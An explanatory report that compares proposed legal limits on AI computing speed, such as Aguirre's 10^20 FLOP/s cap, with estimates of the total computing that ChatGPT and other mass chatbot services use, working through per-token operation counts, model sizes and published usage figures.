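# How the total computing of mass chatbot services compares with proposed limits on AI computing speed

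## What limits on AI computing speed have been proposed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT run on specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of arithmetic operations every second. Some people who want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human experts at essentially every intellectual task, propose a legal limit on the number of operations per second. The best-known proposed limit is 10^20 (a 1 followed by twenty zeros) for any AI system. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, proposed it in 2025.

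A limit of this kind is hard to apply to chatbot services with around a billion users, because each conversation takes very little computing but all of them together take a great deal. A regulator who adds them up might find an ordinary consumer product in breach of a rule against superintelligence, even though no single conversation comes close to a breach. The rule for what to add together, or aggregation rule, therefore matters as much as the numerical limit. The numbers also need care, because several published figures look alike but apply to different things.

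### Units and terms

AI computing consists mostly of multiplications and additions. A single multiplication or addition of numbers with a decimal point is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, gives the example of 3.14 times 2.5 in her newsletter. FLOP measures an amount of computing, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its rate, much as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed.

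The same chip performs more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, so a limit in FLOP/s is ambiguous unless it specifies the length. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, an early version of his proposal, notes that performance can vary by a factor of ten with precision and chip design, and he counts operations on 16-bit numbers. At that precision, one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s, and analysts often express the capacity of other hardware in H100-equivalents. Installed capacity is the rate that a set of chips could reach in theory. The realised rate, which is the average rate over time that serving users requires, can be much lower.

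A chatbot runs on a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network processes and generates text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and each of these active parameters requires roughly one multiplication and one addition. Companies seldom publish the number of active parameters, so estimates have to assume one. A reference model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 x 10^11 operations (FLOP) per token, with 30 billion and 300 billion parameters as low and high cases. If the reference model generates 50 tokens a second for one user, it runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, one ten-millionth of 10^20 FLOP/s.

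Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text through the network and adjusting its parameters, over weeks or months, until it predicts the text well. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. Because training ends, its computation can be given as a total, which Aguirre put at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for the leading models of early 2025. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, so a rate describes it better.

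### Limiting a total and limiting a speed

Most proposals put their main limit on training. One argument for this is that models have generally become more capable as developers gave them more parameters and more training, both of which take computing, as BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* explains. A second, practical argument is that inspectors can measure computing resources by their operations per second, their memory or the connections between devices, and that few companies own enough of them to matter, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

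A limit on training still lets a company use far more computing to run a model that complies with it. Since 2024 developers have sold reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering and do better on hard problems when given more computing. Aguirre estimates that a system reasoning this way needs hundreds or thousands of times more FLOP/s to keep pace with a person. He also worries that several networks, each within the training limit, might together form a system more capable than any of them. A rate cap, which is a legal maximum on the FLOP/s used to run an AI system, would cover both cases.

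Few proposals for international AI agreements limit computing speed. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight such proposals in July 2026. Only four had any numerical thresholds, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists only two with a strict limit on speed: Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s and 10^19 FLOP/s from the plan *A Narrow Path*.

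### How the cap went from 10^16 to 10^20

Aguirre gives his current figures in the chapter *How to not build AGI* of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. (He uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI at or above top expert level on essentially all human cognitive tasks.) He proposes that governments impose two hard limits: 10^27 FLOP on the total computing that goes into any AI output, including training, and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a system computes its outputs. An international agency could later raise or lower both limits. The essay's *Appendixes* place any model above either limit in the highest of five risk tiers, where governments would ban training and deployment until an international agreement lifted the cap.

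A machine running at the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach the limit of 10^27 total FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

One early draft of the essay left the limits as letters, N for training and M for inference. Another set them at 10^26 FLOP for training and 10 petaFLOP/s (10^16 FLOP/s) for inference. Compared with that second draft, the final essay's training limit is ten times higher and its inference limit is ten thousand times higher.

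The 10^16 FLOP/s cap came from Aguirre's estimate that an AI system needs between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person does. He took a leaked figure of 560 trillion FLOP per token for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and multiplied it by the seven or so tokens per second that he thought would keep up with human thought. The result also fell within rough estimates of the human brain's computing capacity. On these numbers, the cap would have held each AI system to roughly the pace of one person or a few.

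The leaked figure is almost certainly a thousand times too high. At two operations per active parameter, 560 trillion FLOP per token implies a model with 280 trillion active parameters, which is 2,800 times the reference model and far larger than any model a company is known to run. A figure of 560 billion FLOP per token would imply 280 billion active parameters, a plausible size, and about 4 x 10^12 FLOP/s at seven tokens a second. The draft cap of 10^16 FLOP/s would then have let one system produce as much text as about 2,500 people. The error doesn't make 10^16 a bad choice, but the cap no longer corresponds to human speed, which had seemed to justify it.

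The essay gives less justification for the 10^20 FLOP/s cap than for the 10^27 FLOP cap. A note explains that 10^27 was more than any developer had used to train a system at the time, but there is no such note for 10^20. The provision's general rationale is that total computation is an imperfect proxy for capability and risk, but can serve as a backstop because regulators can measure and verify it. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that competent people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching human speed would then take around 10^20 FLOP/s. If he had this estimate in mind, the cap allows the strongest reasoning system of early 2025 to work about as fast as a person and no faster. However, the provision does not cite the estimate, and the match may be a coincidence.

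That estimate also looks too high. With the reference model, 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP is enough to generate 5 to 50 billion tokens, so o3 would have had to write the equivalent of at least tens of thousands of books about a single puzzle. Even a model with 300 billion active parameters would have to produce more than a billion tokens. If the o3 figure contains the mistake about GPT-4, then human-speed reasoning of that kind needs closer to 10^17 FLOP/s, and a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow about a thousand times that.

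Two other factors probably pushed the cap up. First, 10^16 FLOP/s is the peak speed of only ten H100s, and Aguirre calculated in the draft that a top-end consumer graphics card, at 3.3 x 10^14 FLOP/s, might reach it within a decade or so. A worldwide ban that covered gaming computers would be hard to defend. Second, the drafts limited the running of "a given neural network", while the final essay limits an AI system made of connected networks and other software. A larger system needs a higher cap, but that alone would hardly justify a ten-thousandfold increase.

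Aguirre intends the caps to stop a runaway advance to superintelligence. He writes that a limit on computing is a blunt tool and, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent AGI that could badly disrupt society. To prevent that, he relies on legal liability and licensing. He would enforce the running cap partly in hardware, by restricting which chips may connect to each other. A draft includes a proposal for a compulsory pause between successive computations once a system has used more than a set amount.

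### Thresholds that trigger oversight

Proposals also include computing speeds above which an operator may continue but must report, obtain a licence or accept monitoring. These thresholds are much lower than the proposed caps, and there are more of them.

Aguirre's reporting threshold is 10^18 FLOP/s. Operators would report the computing behind every model that runs faster than this, at first with good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually with cryptographic proof attached to each output. *Keep the Future Human* equates the threshold with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. The B200 figure assumes 10^16 FLOP/s per chip, which the chip reaches only with numbers much shorter than 16 bits, so the threshold is several times stricter or looser depending on the numerical precision the regulator uses to count operations. The plan would also require any cluster of closely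 connected chips *capable* of 10^18 FLOP/s to get regular permission from a remote "governor" to go on computing, whatever it was doing.

*Keep the Future Human* also proposes making developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI liable for harm even without fault, unless they qualify for an exemption. One exemption covers models that stay below a computing threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. For running speed, that threshold would be 10^19 FLOP/s or less.

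ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, proposes a still lower threshold. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 100 H100s. Licensees would track their hardware and check their customers' identities. The stated purpose is to keep large-scale computing from going into unregulated AI development. A separate licence would cover training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A licensed data centre could run a chatbot at any speed the regulator allowed, so the compute licence threshold does not itself cap chatbot speed.

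The lowest threshold is in a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues published in 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The treaty would require monitoring of any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, or about 1.6 x 10^16 FLOP/s. It would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, and restrict dangerous AI research. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the thresholds are cautious because nobody knows how much computing dangerous capabilities require, algorithms will keep improving before any treaty takes effect, and current models are already strong. The treaty does not cap the speed of serving users, and its drafters want people to keep access to today's AI applications. Koopmanschap and Barten find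 restrictions on chips' FLOP rates among the treaty's possible hardware controls, but the treaty gives no number for them. It is probably the strictest of the plans on training, but a chatbot with a billion users could operate under it, in monitored buildings, with no numerical limit on its speed.

Low thresholds are harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and a facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Aguirre's cap is ten times the speed of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 10^19 FLOP/s, so satellites would probably reveal a facility at the cap if nobody tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000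 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that reaches the cap, though they think a site that large would be difficult to conceal. A facility at any of the regulated thresholds might escape notice even if nobody tried to hide it. Enforcing the lower thresholds depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards. The estimate of 10,000 rests on a single open-source analysis, which found every larger site in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

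### The uncertain figure of 10^19

*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is a three-phase plan whose first measures aim to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it proposes a ban above 10^27 FLOP of total computing and above 10^19 FLOP/s of processing speed, with licensing from 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s.

Their entry for 10^19 does not specify whether the limit applies to a running AI system, as Aguirre's does, or to a data centre. A data centre limit is more likely, because ControlAI's licensing thresholds are identical to those of *A Narrow Path*, which applies its 10^17 threshold to data centres and cloud providers. Limiting data centres would also help enforce a limit on training, since a facility held to 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to perform 10^27 FLOP. The difference matters greatly for chatbots.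 A company could serve any number of people under a data centre limit by building more data centres, but a limit on the running system might not allow this. Comparing a chatbot service's total with the 10^19 figure is therefore only meaningful under the stricter reading, in which the limit applies to the running system.

Aguirre endorses both his own plan and *A Narrow Path*, which he calls more centralised and politically harder. ControlAI's most prominent advocates have since emphasised hardware less. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on new American data centres because dangerous AI could still be built under it, and ask for a prohibition of superintelligence itself.

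### The same number in the 2023 executive order

The figure of 10^20 operations per second appeared in American policy before Aguirre used it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The order defined a cluster as machines in one data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. It also required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which a cluster running at 10^20 operations per second could perform in under 12 days.

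The order set a threshold for computing speed, as a rate cap would, but companies above it only had to report their clusters and could keep operating them. The threshold applied to installed capacity, so an idle cluster counted as much as a busy one. It also applied to each site separately, so a company with twenty data centres, each just under the threshold, had no clusters to report. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

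### Legal status and other yardsticks

No country has passed a law capping AI computing speed. Legislators who set computing thresholds for AI models have generally based them on the total computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that such thresholds may not last, because new model designs need less computing to train, and names alternatives such as benchmark scores, revenue and the number of users.

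| Proposal or rule | Total computing (FLOP) | Computing speed (FLOP/s) | What the speed figure applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, 2024 draft | Ban above 10^26; registration above 10^25 | Ban above 10^16; extra verification from 10^16 | Ban: a running neural network. Verification: connected clusters |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | Ban above 10^27; reporting above 10^25 | Ban above 10^20; reporting above 10^18; extra verification from 10^18 | Ban and reporting: a running AI system or model. Verification: connected clusters |
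| *Keep the Future Human*, liability exemption | At most 10^26 | At most 10^19 | A running model |
| *A Narrow Path*, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | Ban above 10^27; licence above 10^25 | Ban above 10^19; licence above 10^17 | Unspecified in the listing; probably data centres |
| ControlAI, national regulator | Licence above 10^25 | Licence above 10^17 | Data centres and cloud providers |
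| MIRI, draft treaty | Ban above 10^24 (10^23 for further training of an existing model); monitoring from 10^22 | No ban; monitoring above 16 H100s, about 1.6 x 10^16 | Sets of chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | Ban above 10^25 | None | – |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded 2025) | Reporting above 10^26 | Reporting from 10^20 | Peak capacity of a training cluster in one data centre |

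## How many operations does one chatbot answer take?

A chatbot answer takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token the model reads or writes. For the reference model, a 500-token answer (about 375 words) takes 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 at peak speed would perform in a tenth of a second. Long prompts or hidden reasoning can raise the figure ten or twenty times. Because the models' sizes are unknown, the estimate could also be about three times too high or too low.

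### Two operations per active parameter

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. To produce one output number, a layer multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. With 10,000 inputs, that takes 10,000 multiplications and 9,999 additions, or almost exactly two operations per weight. Every other output number has its own 10,000 weights, so the ratio is the same for the whole layer and approximately the same for the whole network. The reference model's figure of 2 x 10^11 FLOP per token comes from this ratio.

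Numerical precision changes how fast a chip works but not this count, since the chip still has to do the same multiplications.

Most large models are now mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain a large number of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The other experts take up memory but add no arithmetic. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. It estimates 50 billion active parameters, which is exactly 16/896 of the total. That estimate is probably too low because every token also passes through parts of the network outside the experts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, lists 104 billion active parameters for the later Kimi K3.1 Pro, which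 has the same total.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

In the first stage of answering, called prefill, a model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. Decode is slower, mainly because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, but waiting adds no operations. Both stages normally use the same number of weights per token, so processing a prompt token takes about as many operations as generating an answer token. One exception is DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which activates 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode, according to Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*.

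The figure of 10^14 FLOP for a short answer counts only the generation of the answer, at 2 x 10^11 FLOP for each of 500 tokens. Processing a typed question of 50 tokens would add a tenth to the total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, gives the same figure for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025). It meant the estimate to err on the high side, so it used the upper end of its range for GPT-4o's size and assumed 500 tokens, although answers in a large collection of chatbot conversations averaged fewer than 270.

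Prompts can be far longer than that. A user may attach a document, and the service adds its own instructions and the earlier part of the conversation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a general request as 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. If no work is reused from earlier requests, the reference model needs 9,000 x 2 x 10^11 = 1.8 x 10^15 FLOP for this, or 18 times as much as for the short answer. Reading the input accounts for eight ninths of that total.

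Epoch AI based those lengths on traffic through OpenRouter, where the average request had about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models, largely to developers, whose requests often contain code or long instructions. Consumer chats are probably shorter, so 1.8 x 10^15 FLOP fits a demanding request better than an average one. A system running at Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s could produce a million of the short answers per second, or about 55,000 of the long ones.

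### When long contexts matter

The two-operation rule leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the text before it. For every token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, from each earlier token. The comparison determines how much weight to give to a third list, the earlier token's value. The model does this many times in parallel in each layer, in units called attention heads. Epoch AI gives the cost as:

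attention FLOP per token = 2 x (d_k + d_v) x context length x heads x layers

Here d_k and d_v are the lengths of the key and value lists, and the context length is the number of tokens to look back over. The factor of two again stands for one multiplication and one addition.

Kimi K2.6, the model in Epoch AI's calculation, has 61 layers, each with 64 attention heads that work with lists of 128 numbers. For each token processed, attention therefore takes about 2 x 10^6 FLOP per earlier token. The 32 billion active parameters take 6.4 x 10^10 FLOP per token, so the two are equal when about 32,000 tokens come before the current one. In decode, they are equal at roughly 8,000 to 11,000 tokens, because Kimi K2.6 stores keys and values in a compressed form to save memory, and working directly on that form takes three or four times as much arithmetic.

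If the reference model had the same attention design as Kimi K2.6, attention would add about 7% to the total of 1.8 x 10^15 FLOP for the request with 8,000 input tokens, where the average input token has only 4,000 tokens before it. A model with 100 billion active parameters would probably have somewhat larger attention layers, but even twice as much attention computation would add only 14%, so the simple rule is accurate enough for ordinary chats.

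Counting only the operations for the model's weights underestimates the total for very long inputs, because attention compares pairs of tokens and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. With 128,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the weights take 2.6 x 10^16 FLOP and attention adds about two thirds, for a total of 4.3 x 10^16. Epoch AI's 2025 energy estimates show the same effect. A query with 10,000 input tokens takes 2.5 watt-hours and one with 100,000 takes almost 40, which is about sixteen times the energy for ten times the input.

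Newer designs weaken this effect. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes one such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 layers of sparse attention. Kimi Delta Attention condenses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, while sparse attention uses only selected earlier tokens. It is unknown whether the leading closed models use anything similar.

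### Reusing earlier work

All of these figures assume that the model uses a KV cache, which stores the keys and values it has already computed. Without one, the model would have to process the entire text again for every new token, and the request with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens would take about 1.7 x 10^18 FLOP, nearly a thousand times as much.

A service can also keep the cache from one request to the next. This matters in chats, where each new message arrives with the whole conversation so far. In a conversation of ten 100-token questions and ten 500-token answers, the reference model processes 33,000 tokens if it rereads everything at every turn, which takes 6.6 x 10^15 FLOP. If it reuses the cache, it processes only the 6,000 new tokens, which takes 1.2 x 10^15 FLOP. If 90% of the 8,000-token prompt were already in the cache, that request would fall from 1.8 x 10^15 to 3.6 x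 10^14 FLOP. The new tokens still have to attend to the cached ones, so the attention term doesn't shrink as much.

Prices suggest that the saving is large. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic charges developers $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5, but $0.50 if the tokens are cached. Prices don't directly measure costs, and storing the cache takes memory, but a 90% discount would be hard to explain if reuse saved little.

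Another common technique, speculative decoding, slightly raises the number of operations. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match what it would have written. Epoch AI estimates that this can triple the speed of writing when memory is the bottleneck, and treats the draft model's computation as negligible. The extra operations come from checking guesses that are rejected. If the main model checked four tokens for every three it kept, writing would take a third more operations, but the total for the request with 8,000 input tokens would rise by less than 4%, because drafting doesn't affect the reading stage.

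### Hidden reasoning, images and video

Chatbots usually hide most of the intermediate steps that reasoning models write, but each hidden token takes as many operations as a visible one. If the reference model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer, it performs 1.1 x 10^15 FLOP, eleven times as many as for the answer alone.

The amount of reasoning in a typical answer is less clear. When Epoch AI tried OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini in early 2025 on a small sample of one researcher's chats, both produced about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. That would put a short answer at 2.5 x 10^14 FLOP. Hard problems take far more, as do research tools that process many web pages before replying. A service's average therefore depends heavily on how often it reasons at length. If one answer in ten took 5,000 reasoning tokens and the rest took none, that tenth would account for more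 than half of the operations.

Computing for images and video is harder to estimate. Epoch AI leaves image generation out of its ChatGPT figure, and the rule of two operations per parameter can't be applied without knowing the generator's size. Many image generators start from random noise and refine the whole picture in repeated passes. A hypothetical generator with 10 billion parameters that made 30 passes over a picture divided into 4,000 patches would perform about 2.4 x 10^15 FLOP, about as much as 24 short text answers. A video clip equivalent to 30 such pictures would take at least 7 x 10^16 FLOP. These sizes are illustrative and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but they suggest that totals based on text alone could leave out a substantial part of a service's computing.

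### How large are the models now in service?

Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, so the sizes of these models are public. Almost all the large ones are mixture-of-experts models that activate about 3 or 4% of their parameters. The figures below come from Raschka and Artificial Analysis, including the latter's April 2026 comparison.

| Open-weight model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token |
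|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion (writing) | 3.2 x 10^10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 6.4 x 10^10 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 8.4 x 10^10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.8 x 10^10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2.1 x 10^11 |

The reference model is thus about as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro and two to six times as large as the others. But none of these is the model behind ChatGPT or Gemini, and outsiders have to infer the sizes of those two services' models from indirect evidence.

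Price and speed are the usual clues to a model's size, since a smaller model is cheaper and faster to run. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used them to argue that developers had stopped making each generation of models bigger. In 2026 Epoch AI guessed from prices that Kimi K2.6 was much smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but probably larger than GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 cost developers 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI assumed that half of OpenAI's price was profit and that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, charged close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run as Kimi K2.6. If running costs rose in proportion to active parameters, GPT-5.5 would have about 120 billion active parameters and GPT-5.4 mini about 16 billion. These figures are rough, because costs also depend on memory, hardware and the length of requests.

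Another method estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can reproduce, on the theory that facts take up space in the weights. According to longform.social, Bojie Li and colleagues calibrated this method on models of known size and estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion total parameters, Claude Opus 4.6 has 5.3 trillion and GPT-5 Mini has 410 billion. If GPT-5.5 activates 3% of its parameters, as many open-weight models do, it has about 290 billion active, more than twice what its price suggests. About two thirds of the estimates for models of known size were within a factor of two of the true size, but the largest closed models are outside the size range where anyone can check the method. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* disputes the headline sizes, and discussion of it centres on the quality of the questions and how the method scores wrong answers.

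### A bound from training

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that this was far less than outsiders had assumed. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that the total includes the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems.

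A limit on training implies a limit on size, provided that one knows how much text the model learned from. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token. Two are for processing the token, as in ordinary use, and about four are for working out how to adjust the weights. A model with N active parameters that trains on D tokens therefore needs 6 x N x D FLOP. If D is r times N, the largest model that fits within a budget C has N = √(C / 6r) active parameters. For a budget of 10^26 FLOP, the result depends strongly on r:

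| Training tokens per active parameter (r) | Largest model within 10^26 FLOP | Basis for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 910 billion | The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 for models that use all their parameters |
| 60 | 530 billion | Vladimir Nesov's current assumption for Claude Opus 4 models |
| 120 | 370 billion | Nesov's earlier assumption |
| 400 | 200 billion | DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens |

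*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) reviews the research on scaling laws, which includes the Chinchilla rule. The rule gives the best model for a fixed amount of training computation. A company that will serve a model to millions of people has a reason to train a smaller one for longer, because each answer then takes fewer operations. This makes the higher ratios more plausible for chatbots. The later stages of training also use part of the budget, and if they took half, every model size in the table would fall by about 30%.

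Even so, the bound is loose. A model with 300 billion active parameters fits within 10^26 FLOP if it trains on fewer than 185 tokens per parameter. Nesov, who commented in the same thread, lowered his estimate for the Opus 4 models only from 650 billion to about 450 billion after the announcement. He also pointed out that "most" allows exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If Fable 5 took 3 x 10^26, which he considers possible, it could have about 900 billion active parameters, at 60 training tokens per parameter.

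### Why 30 to 300 billion

The low case, 30 billion, is close to the figure for Kimi K2.6 and probably above the smallest models that chatbots use for simple questions. The high case matches the larger of the two estimates for GPT-5.5. The range is meant for the average model behind a mass service, weighted by the tokens each model processes, so some individual models almost certainly fall outside it, including the Opus models if Nesov is right. Large models are expensive to run, which gives companies good reason to serve free users with smaller ones, and 100 billion is probably too high for free use alone. Paying customers raise the average because they use larger models and send longer requests.

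Every figure for the reference model scales in direct proportion to its size, apart from the attention term, which the following table omits.

| Request | Low case (30 billion) | Reference model (100 billion) | High case (300 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-token answer, prompt ignored | 3 x 10^13 | 10^14 | 3 x 10^14 |
| 8,000 tokens in (90% cached), 1,000 out | 1.1 x 10^14 | 3.6 x 10^14 | 1.1 x 10^15 |
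| 5,000 hidden reasoning tokens, then a 500-token answer | 3.3 x 10^14 | 1.1 x 10^15 | 3.3 x 10^15 |
| 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out, nothing cached | 5.4 x 10^14 | 1.8 x 10^15 | 5.4 x 10^15 |
| 25,000 tokens in, 1,000 out (typical of coding agents), nothing cached | 1.6 x 10^15 | 5.2 x 10^15 | 1.6 x 10^16 |

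## How many operations per second do published usage figures imply?

Serving ChatGPT's messages probably takes about 2 x 10^19 FLOP/s, a fifth of Aguirre's proposed cap. This estimate could be twenty times too high or too low, because OpenAI publishes how many messages people send but not how long they are. Google publishes a count of tokens, so its estimate doesn't depend on guessing message length. All of Google's AI products together take about 2 x 10^20 FLOP/s if their average model is as large as the reference model, though it is probably smaller. Most of Google's tokens probably come from products other than its chatbot.

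### How many messages ChatGPT receives

OpenAI announced at its developer conference in September 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The latest official message count, 2.5 billion a day, dates from mid-2025, when ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still gives that figure. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* takes it from an analysis by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, and BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed it to the press.

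Panto, a collection of statistics, lists 18 billion messages a week for July 2025, or 2.6 billion a day. Feedough, another collection, lists 3 billion a day for August 2025, but that figure covers all of OpenAI's products. Outsiders can't check these figures. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) points out that almost everything the public knows about ChatGPT use comes from OpenAI's own aggregate reports.

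2.6 billion messages a day is about 30,000 a second. Updating that figure requires guessing how many messages each user now sends, which seems to change slowly. In early 2025, Epoch AI put ChatGPT at 300 million users and 1 billion messages a day, or 3.3 per user. By the middle of that year, the average was 3.7. If it is still 3.7, 1.2 billion users send 4.4 billion messages a day, or about 51,000 a second.

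The average number of messages each user sends per day may have risen since 2025. OpenAI studied a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026 and found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Applying this 50% increase to everyone gives 6.6 billion messages a day. That is a reasonable upper figure, but it is probably too high, because the 2025 average already included long-standing users and newcomers keep pulling the average down.

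These figures are averages over the day. Only 330 million of the 2.5 billion daily messages in 2025 came from the United States, according to BGR, so use is spread over many time zones and the busiest hour is probably not many times busier than the average.

### From messages to operations

Multiplying messages per second by the reference model's FLOP per request gives the realised rate:

| Messages per day | 500-token answer, prompt ignored | 8,000 tokens in (90% cached), 1,000 out | 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out, nothing cached |
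|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion (mid-2025 count) | 3.0 x 10^18 | 1.1 x 10^19 | 5.4 x 10^19 |
| 4.4 billion (same use per person, 1.2 billion users) | 5.1 x 10^18 | 1.8 x 10^19 | 9.2 x 10^19 |
| 6.6 billion (50% more use per person) | 7.6 x 10^18 | 2.8 x 10^19 | 1.4 x 10^20 |

The left-hand column is almost certainly too low because it leaves out the conversation so far, the service's own instructions and any hidden reasoning. The right-hand column applies a developer's long inputs to every user, with no reduction for caching. That doesn't fit a service where over 70% of messages were unrelated to work, as United Nations University reports.

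The middle column seems the best guess. It is based on 1,800 new tokens per message, 800 of them input and 1,000 output. Visible answers are usually much shorter than 1,000 tokens, which leaves room for a moderate amount of reasoning. The 90% cached share is less certain, because a service can't keep every cache forever, and the model may have to process the whole conversation again when someone returns the next day.

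Web searches could raise the estimate considerably, because the model has to read pages that it has not seen in that conversation. Suppose that one message in ten involved a search, and that the model then read 25,000 new tokens and wrote 1,000, using 5.2 x 10^15 FLOP. The average message would take 8.4 x 10^14 FLOP instead of 3.6 x 10^14, and the realised rate at 4.4 billion messages a day would rise from 1.8 x 10^19 to 4.3 x 10^19 FLOP/s. How often ChatGPT searches and how much it reads each time are unknown, but OpenAI reported in 2026 that use of the search feature had nearly tripled in a year.

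The number of operations also depends on the model's size, and most people don't get the largest model. OpenAI had over 50 million subscribers when it had more than 900 million weekly users, so about 17 in 18 people used ChatGPT without paying. Suppose free users get a model with 30 billion active parameters and subscribers get one with 300 billion. If a subscriber uses five times as many tokens as a free user, the average token uses about 90 billion active parameters, and subscribers account for about three quarters of the operations. If a subscriber uses only twice as many tokens, the average falls to about 60 billion. The reference model's 100 billion is therefore plausible for ChatGPT, if anything a little high.

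### OpenAI's other traffic

OpenAI also sells access to its models through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests directly. In the same 2026 announcement, OpenAI reported API traffic of more than 15 billion tokens a minute. At that rate, 250 million tokens a second, the reference model would need 5 x 10^19 FLOP/s, nearly three times the middle estimate for ChatGPT's messages. The low and high model sizes would need 1.5 x 10^19 and 1.5 x 10^20 FLOP/s.

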